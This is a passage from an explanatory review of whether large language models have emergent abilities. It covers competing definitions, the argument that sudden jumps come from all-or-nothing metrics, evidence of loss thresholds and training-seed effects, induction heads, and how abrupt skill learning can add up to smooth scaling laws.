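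A smaller model can have an ability that larger models lack. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to what guessing would achieve. PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, with slightly less training compute than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be due to better training text, including more computer code and more languages, and to changes in the model's design.

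Similarly, training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with about 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got the same effect in a model with 11 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a threshold as specific to a family of models, not as a fixed property of the ability. Whether an ability counts as emergent under the first meaning can thus change from one year to the next.

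The third meaning matters most to a developer deciding whether to spend ten times as much on training. Developers can easily plan for a sudden jump in ability if they know at what scale it will happen, while even a smooth rise can cause problems if nobody is measuring it.

### The objection from complex systems

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that only the fourth meaning should count as emergence. They study complex systems, a field in which the term has a narrower sense. A complete description of a liquid would list the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts how the liquid will flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. The bulk behaviour is emergent because scientists can use this much shorter description and ignore the molecules, even if nothing changes abruptly.

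By this standard, no chart of benchmark scores can establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network, and list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- The system goes through something like a phase transition.
- The model compresses information and uses the compressed form.
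- It develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

They also distinguish language models from the usual examples of emergence in physics. A quartz crystal produces electricity under pressure because of how simple, nearly identical atoms combine, and nobody designed it to. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model to fit a vast amount of human writing, so a new ability may simply have been learned from that text. A sudden jump in ability is not enough to establish emergence, because an ordinary computer program may also do nothing useful until its last loop is written.

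Krakauer and colleagues' best example of what would count as emergence is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues doubt even this example, because later work suggested that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model relied on it to choose moves was weak.

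Others are more comfortable with the 2022 usage. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept from physics to sociology, credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition "concrete and rigorous". In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík takes a position between the two. He agrees that the definition depends too much on outward behaviour. He notes that if developers had only ever trained very large models, nobody could call any ability emergent, although the models would be exactly the same. But he considers LLMs' abilities truly emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single artificial neurons. Rogers and Luccioni had already noted the drawback that this view applies equally to a small network that sorts film reviews into good and bad.

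Much of this dispute is about what the word "emergent" means. A developer can use the 2022 definition to ask what the next model might do without claiming that the model resembles a fluid. The criticism still matters in practice because a benchmark score can jump when a model has memorised similar questions or found a shortcut, and such an ability may fail elsewhere. Evidence of an internal mechanism would help to identify these cases. Berti and colleagues adopt such evidence as their standard, but acknowledge that researchers have not applied this standard to most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

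### Whether the abilities are only learning from examples

Most of the tasks in the 2022 survey used prompts with a few worked examples. In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from such examples without any change to the model's parameters. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) argues that this ability, together with memory and knowledge of language, accounts for most of the other abilities described as emergent.

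Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, models given no examples in the prompt did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two is a set of questions about Hindu mythology, which mainly tests memory, and the other tests the grammar of sentences with invented words. Lu and colleagues concluded that scale had not given the models separate new reasoning abilities.

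Models trained to follow instructions challenge this view because they can do many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues reply that such training probably teaches a model to apply in-context learning implicitly, with the instruction taking the place of the examples. *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (2023) offers some support, finding that examples in a prompt change a model's internal states much as training on those examples would. The two processes may therefore have similar effects, but that does not prove that instruction-following is only in-context learning.

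Berti and colleagues object that the experiments are out of date, and cite later models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on graduate-level science questions. That score is a strong reason to doubt the claim that language models can't reason, but it doesn't show where the ability comes from. Models like o3 have had extensive further training, which Lu and colleagues would expect to change what a model can do without examples.

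Havlík objects, more basically, that using the examples in a prompt is itself something the model does. If small models cannot learn a task from examples and large ones can, the larger models have a new ability under the 2022 definition, whatever we call it.

The proposal would still make forecasting simpler if it were right, since developers could track one general ability instead of waiting for dozens of separate abilities to appear unexpectedly. But it doesn't explain the differences between tasks. GPT-3 could learn three-digit addition from a few examples, yet an example did not help it with Word in Context.

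## The argument that emergence is an artefact of measurement

The developers of BIG-bench noticed in 2022 that many sudden improvements disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this observation into a general argument and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They challenged the claim that a model family's outputs on particular tasks change sharply and unpredictably as the models grow. In their view, the outputs often improve steadily, and the jump comes from how researchers score them.

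The argument has four premises:

1. As models grow, their error on each token of an answer falls smoothly.
2. Some metrics give no credit for a partly right answer, which turns the smooth fall in error into a steep rise in score.
3. Small test sets miss the rare successes of small models, so these models seem to lack the ability altogether.
4. Nearly all reported cases of emergence used metrics of this kind.

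If all four are true, the metric produces the jump, and scoring the same answers another way should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that most charts include few large models, which makes any rise look more abrupt.

### How steady improvement produces a jump

The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token, L, falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Since loss is −ln p, the probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−L). If an answer has n tokens and the model's errors are independent of one another, then

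chance that the whole answer is right = pⁿ = e^(−nL)

average number of wrong tokens = n × (1 − p)

An all-or-nothing metric follows the first formula. Token edit distance, which counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, roughly follows the second. For a ten-token answer, the two give very different pictures of the same progress:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
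|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. When accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, errors fall from five to two on average, but the score rises by only 11 points. The rise from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and adds about 80 points.

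On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right, towards larger models, without making it steeper, because n only multiplies the loss in the formula. A chart of a one-token task may start halfway up the curve. Over the same range of models, a chart of a ten-token task also includes the long flat stretch near zero, which makes the later rise look sudden.

A steep curve can still be predictable. Taking logarithms gives −ln(score) = nL, which falls as a power law if the loss L does. OpenAI used a law of this form to forecast GPT-4's coding results. But the method works only if small models score above zero, which they may not do on a small test. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, and a model with a 0.1% chance of getting each question right would score zero about nine times in ten.

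The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Errors may cluster in the hardest questions. If a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.90 got every token right in nine answers out of ten and every token wrong in the tenth, it would score 90%, not the 35% that the formula predicts. The more the errors cluster, the closer the all-or-nothing score stays to the per-token accuracy, and the less the metric can explain an apparent jump in ability.

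Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way, because most don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that the mark for a question also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options, so a tiny change in probabilities can flip it. But the score on a whole test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same scale, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

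### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, one of the best-known cases of emergence. They asked four models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they counted only completely right answers, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

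They then generated more test questions to measure very low accuracies. Every model did better than chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as the formula pⁿ predicts.

Berti and colleagues find this less convincing. They see irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves and note that Schaeffer and colleagues say the results match their model "qualitatively" but report no statistical test. They also object that the chart of the larger test sets has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. A logarithmic axis can reasonably show that small models sometimes succeed, but it can't show that the later rise is gentle. There were also only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the data provide little evidence about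 the shape of the curve between them.

The next test was a survey of BIG-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an emergence score, the same quantity as breakthroughness, for combinations of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. They also examined a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. These appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two metrics accounted for over 92% of them:

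- **Multiple choice grade** gives a mark if the right option has the highest probability.
- **Exact string match** gives a mark if the output is identical to the expected answer.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a very common metric would account for many emergent cases even if it did nothing to cause them. The lack of jumps under most other metrics is more informative, since BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways. But Berti and colleagues report that the survey counted a combination as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, and argue that scores of 20 to 100 could also qualify. Even 20 is a high threshold, since their example of a jump from 20% to 90% scores only 8.5. The hand-labelled list doesn't depend on a threshold, though, and it points to the same kind of metric.

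BIG-bench had published the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, which allowed a more direct check. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. According to Berti and colleagues, this check covered only three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump before the rescoring.

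For the last test, the researchers tried to create emergence on purpose. They chose image models because they knew of no reports of sudden jumps there, and trained three kinds of network:

| Task | Ordinary measure | Measure that produced a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Compress small photographs and reconstruct them | Average squared error | Share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off |
| Classify handwritten characters from many alphabets | Share of characters right | Share of sets in which every character is right |
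| Recognise handwritten digits | Share of digits right | Share of sets of up to ten in which every digit is right |

In each case the ordinary measure improved gradually as the networks grew, while the new one rose sharply and resembled a published chart of an emergent ability. This proves that a metric can create an apparent jump, but the relevant evidence on whether metrics caused the jumps in language models is the arithmetic and LaMDA results.

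### Smooth loss on average and on single tasks

Scaling laws support the premise that error falls smoothly, but they describe average loss over a large body of text. The argument requires error to fall smoothly on the tokens of the particular task. Slides from a Stanford (2026) reading group make a similar objection, that the whole discussion requires an underlying scaling law.

Loss on a particular task can fall much more than average loss on text, as GPT-3's three-digit addition shows. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest models, which, by the formula for whole answers, means that loss on the answer fell to about an eleventh of its previous value. The 2020 scaling law predicts that the same increase in parameters would lower average loss on text by only about 18%. If each answer had three digits and the errors were independent, accuracy per digit would have risen from 43%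 to 93%. Partial credit therefore reveals the smaller model's progress, but the improvement between the two models is still large, and the scaling law for text would not have predicted it.

Average loss can fall smoothly even if each token becomes predictable suddenly, as long as different tokens do so at different scales. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and colleagues, proposes that models improve in roughly this way, by acquiring discrete pieces of knowledge or skill. In an artificial task designed to fit the theory, the loss on each example dropped sharply at a particular scale. In ordinary text, the loss on most tokens fell at several scales, but on some it fell in a single sudden drop. Michaud and colleagues caution that these sudden drops might be noise, and that repeated training runs at each model size would be needed to find out.

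*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) records the loss on a million individual tokens in context during pretraining and shows clear examples from ten stages of training. In these examples, the loss fell mostly within one limited period, which came early for some tokens and late for others. The curves follow models during training and do not compare finished models of different sizes, so they support the objection only indirectly.

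One reply is that the same averaging happens within a test, which contains many tokens. If the model learns them at different scales, the test's overall error will also fall smoothly. A jump would require many of the test's answers to depend on one skill that the model acquires all at once. Whether that happens has to be tested for each task, and Schaeffer and colleagues checked only a few directly. They accept that some abilities may appear abruptly because the underlying scaling law has a break, as Caballero and colleagues had suggested, and others because of the metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* overstates this evidence when it describes the underlying measures in general as following "a smooth, predictable power law".

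### When only a complete answer is useful

Another objection accepts the mathematics but denies that the jump is an illusion. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make a related criticism of token edit distance. If a model answers 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724, its answer is only one edit away from correct but is wrong by 7,000.

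There is also a case for partial credit. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the research, notes that exact match scores an answer with one wrong digit the same as a wildly wrong one, which hides the progress of small models. Exact match shows whether a user could rely on the answer, while edit distance shows whether the model is getting closer to being reliable.

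Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak agrees that many abrupt jumps in performance disappear under another metric, but not that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. The steep curve in these cases reflects how the task works.

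For long tasks, this effect can make small gains in accuracy very valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 92% accuracy per step, the model can complete about 8 steps. It needs about 96% for 16 steps and 98% for 32. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so a benchmark of single steps could show diminishing returns while the length of task the model can finish keeps doubling. The paper suggests that this length may be a better guide to economic value. The calculation is simplified, since the paper's experiments show that accuracy changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their mistakes.

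The Stanford slides add that sharp transitions are common in mathematics even when the underlying quantities change smoothly. Their example is a random network of points, in which each pair is connected with a certain probability. As that probability rises, the chance that the network contains a group of points all connected to one another can go quickly from almost zero to almost one, and this transition is not an error of measurement.

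Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and large test sets for anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing score. They also note that the best metric depends on what people want from a model. The objection therefore does not refute their explanation of the steep curve, but it does mean that the curve should not be dismissed as unimportant.

### Smooth measures found after the event

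A smooth metric is useful to a developer only if it helps predict the result that matters. Wei said such a metric would be very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one that could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. In the 2022 survey, he and his colleagues had found that loss on the right answers improved even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance, but they could not use that improvement to predict when accuracy would start to rise.

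OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding results only partly answers this challenge, because it left out the hardest problems and used the pass rate itself rather than a separate smooth measure. On multiple-choice tests, a curve that looks smooth after the fact can still be hard to extrapolate. The Brier score smoothed LaMDA's curves, but Schaeffer's own group found in its 2024 study that using the score did not make results on individual questions predictable.

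Barak adds that researchers may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it. He and his colleagues trained small networks to learn parities, which means to determine whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are switched on, without specifying which inputs count. The error and the loss both fell abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant inputs had been growing more gradually. The researchers could use those weights to measure steady progress because they already knew which inputs were relevant. For an ability that no model yet has, researchers may not know what to measure.

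### Tasks that still jump when rescored

Wei's most direct reply is that smoothness on some tasks does not imply smoothness on all of them. For example, when models transcribe text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Since loss already measures gradual changes in probability, an all-or-nothing metric cannot have caused the kink. On arithmetic with modified rules, the loss is somewhat smoother, but scores that give partial credit still rise sharply at the same threshold as accuracy. Berti and colleagues list naming chemical elements and translating from French to English as other tasks on which scores jump despite partial credit.

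Scores on metrics that give partial credit do not always rise gradually, though. Researchers measured the translation result with BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words in a model's output with those in a reference translation. BLEU multiplies the results for the four lengths, so a zero for any length makes the score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that even a perfect three-word translation scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. The translation jump may therefore still come from the metric. This explanation does not work for the phonetic task, where the trend in the loss itself changes.

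Wei also cites tasks on which scores fall as models grow and then rise steeply in the largest ones, and doubts that another metric would make the trend look smooth. He has a good case for tasks scored by exact match, because if accuracy per token rises steadily, the formula pⁿ can make the rise steeper but cannot turn it into a fall. But on a multiple-choice test the metric could produce this pattern, because a wrong option can gain probability faster than the right one for a while and then fall behind.

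Other researchers have since looked for thresholds with continuous metrics. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that some thresholds remained when they used the Brier score. Zhao and colleagues found that successful and unsuccessful training runs still formed separate groups under a continuous measure.

### Which meaning of emergence the argument defeats

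If its premises hold for a task, the argument refutes the claim that the model's underlying performance on that task improves suddenly. The all-or-nothing score still rises steeply, but the rise is no longer evidence that the models themselves changed abruptly. The argument is weaker against the other three meanings of emergence.

An ability can still be new in larger models. The larger test sets showed that small GPT-3 models occasionally got the sums right, so they did not entirely lack the ability to do arithmetic. But a calculator that is right once in a thousand attempts has no practical use. Havlík argues more generally that a continuous metric would not change the fact that a model has acquired an ability.

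The argument also leaves open whether the inside of the model has reorganised itself, because all its evidence concerns outputs.

The argument only partly refutes the claim that abilities emerge unpredictably. It shows that someone with a suitable smooth measure, a reliable scaling law for it and enough test data might have predicted a jump in the score. It does not show that anyone had these in advance. Schaeffer went further in the Stanford HAI article, saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that broad a conclusion, because they covered known tasks with known answers, and the researchers did their analysis after the larger models existed.

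The researchers' written claims became more cautious over time. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version published later that year called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions say that language models may still have emergent abilities. In a 2024 interview with Imbue, *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*, Schaeffer said that "the jury is definitely still out". He said the paper's main lesson was practical, that anyone predicting a model's capabilities has to consider together how the model improves, which metric they use and how much test data they have.

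## Evidence of thresholds that do not depend on the metric

If scoring rules create the apparent jumps in ability, the jumps should disappear under a continuous metric. Several groups have tested this since 2023, and some thresholds remained. But a threshold can be a bend in a curve rather than a jump, and many of the abrupt changes occur during the training of a single model, not between small models and large ones.

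### A threshold in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, tested each one on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute.

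On eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The threshold was about the same for all three models. As the loss fell further, scores rose gradually, without a sudden jump.

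Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the right option began to improve only below the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, started to improve earlier, which might seem to support the argument that the threshold comes from the metric.

They reply that this early improvement does not reflect any knowledge of the questions. If a model always gives option A a probability of 1 on a four-option test, its squared errors add up to 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is half the error, but it knows no more about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models got there only after passing the threshold. Du and colleagues raise the same objection to Schaeffer's rescoring of LaMDA. They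 calculate that only the largest model beat guessing, assuming that Schaeffer's group divided each Brier score by the number of options.

This is good evidence that an all-or-nothing metric does not explain every threshold, but it covers only two of the four benchmarks. An answer on GSM8K counts as right only if it matches the correct answer exactly, and Du and colleagues did not rescore that benchmark.

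The threshold on MMLU might also be the point at which a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format. Zhao and colleagues cite research that attributes the sudden improvement on MMLU to this. However, Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, which is evidence against format as the full explanation. They suspect that MMLU scores improved later because the test is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

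### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols, with scores rescaled so that guessing counts as 0:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as the loss falls. Any scaling law for loss then implies a threshold in model size, which depends on how much text the model has seen. The refitted Chinchilla formula can illustrate this, if we pretend that the threshold of 2.2 applies to its text:

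| Training tokens | Parameters needed to reach a loss of 2.2 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6.7 billion | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 300 billion | 2.8 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |

The same ability could therefore appear at quite different model sizes and amounts of compute. This would help explain why the thresholds in the 2022 survey differed between model families.

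Du and colleagues acknowledge that such a threshold cannot be carried over to models with different training text or another tokenizer. Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues on adapting models to a new language, in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities. The definition also doesn't require an ability to appear suddenly, so one that grows slowly once the loss falls below 2.2 would qualify.

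### How chance in training produces a jump

Zhao's experiments with random seeds, described earlier, suggest another source of jumps. Training runs fall into two clusters, successes and failures, and a larger model is more likely to succeed.

Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success rises steadily over four model sizes:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
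|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average score over many runs | 22% | 39% | 56% | 73% |
| One run per size, first developer | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| One run per size, second developer | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step, but no single model scores near the average. A developer who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump and a 39% chance of seeing the score fall at least once. The jump is real, in that one model can do the task and the other can't, but the model size at which it appears is partly luck and might differ in another set of runs.

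Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in models that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at one size, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs that got more than a fifth of the sums right also rose more gradually, except that highly successful runs appeared abruptly when the models went from two layers to three. The researchers take three layers to be the minimum capacity the task requires. That is smaller than the size at which the most common score jumped, so a developer with one run per size could easily overestimate how large a model the task needs.

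A long sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so the metric might have produced the two clusters. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. This measure is continuous because a small change in the model's probabilities can change the highest loss only slightly. It also registers a single bad digit, which an average over all the digits would hide. The results still formed two clusters.

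They could not afford to pretrain a large language model hundreds of times. Instead, they took two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with different random values, in most cases 80 times. The results for the smaller model depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

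| Share of MMLU questions | Scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0%, because the model did not give a valid option |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around the level of guessing or above |

With 10% MMLU questions, all the runs of the larger model scored around the level of guessing or better. The smaller model's loss on the test also fell into separate clusters, which were very unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test. Its ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump, so a developer who watched only that loss would not have known which runs had failed.

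The Qwen results are weaker evidence about pretraining than the addition results are about small models, because most of each Qwen model kept what it had already learned. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether the model relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Nobody has shown that frontier models trained from scratch would split into clusters in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on a grammar task and found that a larger model can also fail more completely. The models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", and produces nonsense here. The training examples fitted both rules. Models with three layers got about 70% of the test questions right, while most models with six layers got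 100% and some got 0%. The extra layers let a model apply a rule consistently, but in some runs it was the wrong rule.

Average scores can also fall as models grow if each run becomes less likely to succeed. This happened in the counting task, where average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider, although the accuracy of the successful runs rose throughout. Some of the U-shaped trends in larger language models might have a similar cause, but testing this would require many runs at each size.

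### A jump across model sizes in the loss itself

Gu and colleagues (2025) found abrupt changes in learning without using an all-or-nothing score. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu's team mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how much of the biographies the models learned. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size and, separately, at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Below that share, a model memorised almost nothing about the people, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The abrupt changes also appeared in validation loss, which is a continuous measure.

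They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the overall loss most. In a small model, all of it goes to web text, because learning common patterns lowers the loss more than learning facts about a few invented people. As the model grows, it learns the most useful web patterns, and those that remain lower the loss less. Once learning a biography would lower the loss as much as learning the next web pattern, the model starts to learn biographies.

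This is some of the clearest evidence for a threshold in model size, and it includes a reason to expect one. However, the evidence is about memorised facts and does not show that reasoning or coding would appear in the same way.

### Abrupt changes while a model trains

Sudden changes during training are easier to find, because one training run provides hundreds of checkpoints. Windows on Theory describes an early case in the original GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model. The model could judge a sentence's sentiment by comparing the probabilities of "very negative" and "very positive" as continuations. Its performance on this task jumped at some point during pretraining, which took a month on eight graphics processors.

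The formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, is a stronger case because researchers know the mechanism, which has two steps. A component in one layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. A component in a later layer then finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. If a passage contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the model predicts "Potter". A model with a single layer can't do this, because the second step needs the output of the first.

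The sudden change appeared in the loss itself, so no all-or-nothing metric was involved. Olsson's group also altered the network's design so that a single layer could combine neighbouring tokens. One-layer models then showed the same sudden improvement, and larger models showed it earlier than before. This is evidence that the new mechanism caused the improvement rather than just coinciding with it.

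Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for similar changes in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, repeated the training with five random seeds, and examined the words it produced at each stage. Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, several measures changed together:

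- The average length of correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5.
- The variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.
- Correct words became more evenly spread through the text than chance would predict.

The model's use of "you" is a small example of the change. The model first produced mostly "y", then briefly "yo", and then the whole word. The training loss showed no sign of a transition.

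The jump that Hong and Hong report may still come from their metric, although they present their measures as continuous and therefore safe from that criticism. By default, their program chose the most probable character at every step, so a tiny change in probability could switch the output from one character to another. They also counted each word as either correct or incorrect. A smooth improvement in the model's predictions could therefore look abrupt in its text, and the smooth loss curve is consistent with that. The study shows that a small model's output can change quickly, but it provides little evidence that the model reorganised internally.

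### When a jump in training is evidence about model size

A jump during training does not imply a jump between finished models. Induction heads, for instance, form within about the first 5 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3 × 10²¹ for one with 100 billion. All eight GPT-3 models trained on far more than 5 billion tokens, so a test that required only induction heads would show no jump across the GPT-3 family.

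The inference works if the ability depends only on loss, regardless of model size, and the finished models lie on both sides of the threshold. For example, if the threshold is between 2.1 and 2.3, a small model that stops at a loss of 2.3 would lack the ability, and a larger one that reaches 2.1 would have it. Du's results support the first condition, because checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve when performance was plotted against loss, but on most benchmarks they did not when it was plotted against compute.

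Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models to completion, because a checkpoint taken midway has not been through the final part of the learning-rate schedule. Their results were consistent with the curve. But on the four benchmarks with a threshold, all 28 models scored close to chance, so they support only the flat part of the curve. The evidence for the rise comes from checkpoints of only three training runs.

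Evidence from model size is also an uncertain guide to what happens during training. In Zhao's counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect on the lengths they were trained on but never learned to count beyond them, however wide they were. More training on the same examples would probably not have helped. A jump in performance between one layer and two would reflect what the network can represent, and the two-layer model need not improve suddenly at any point in its training.

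### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

Average loss can fall smoothly even if a language model learns each skill abruptly. Michaud and colleagues derive a power law for loss from this idea in their quantization model. It assumes that predicting text requires very many separate skills, and that a language model learns each skill all at once, starting with the most frequently used.

Suppose the most common skill is needed for 1/2 of all tokens, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and the k-th for 1/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to 1. After a model has learned n skills, the share of tokens that need a skill it lacks is exactly 1/(n + 1). If a token has a loss of 3 before the model learns the relevant skill and 1 afterwards, the average loss is

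L = 1 + 2/(n + 1)

| Skills learned | Average loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| 9 | 1.200 | 0.200 |
| 99 | 1.020 | 0.020 |
| 999 | 1.002 | 0.002 |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.0002, too little to see on a chart, but it lowers the loss on the tokens that need that skill from 3 to 1. Scores on a benchmark that tested only this skill would therefore jump under any metric.

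The general result follows in three steps:

1. Let the frequency of the k-th skill be proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α is a positive constant.
2. Adding up the frequencies of all the skills after the n-th gives a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). This is the share of tokens on which the model still does badly.
3. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters, N.

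This gives

reducible loss ∝ N^(−α)

The loss follows a power law because the skill frequencies do. To match the Chinchilla exponent for parameters, about 0.35, the frequencies would have to fall as k^(−1.35).

The same assumptions also predict how loss falls with more data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α at 0.35, the exponent for data should be about 0.26. The original Chinchilla fit gave 0.28, which is close, but the more reliable refit gave 0.37. The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, but in the refit the data exponent is slightly larger.

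The quantization model does not establish that most learning is abrupt. Researchers have no list of the skills in ordinary text and can't measure their frequencies directly. Liu's theory of overlapping features also explains the power law, without requiring skills to follow any particular distribution of frequencies.

Opposing trends within a benchmark can also cancel out for a while. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose. On easy questions, it rose, fell, and then improved steadily. Invented scores for a test with equal numbers of each show the effect:

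| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30% | 40% | 34% | 60% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 26% |
| Whole test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 53% |

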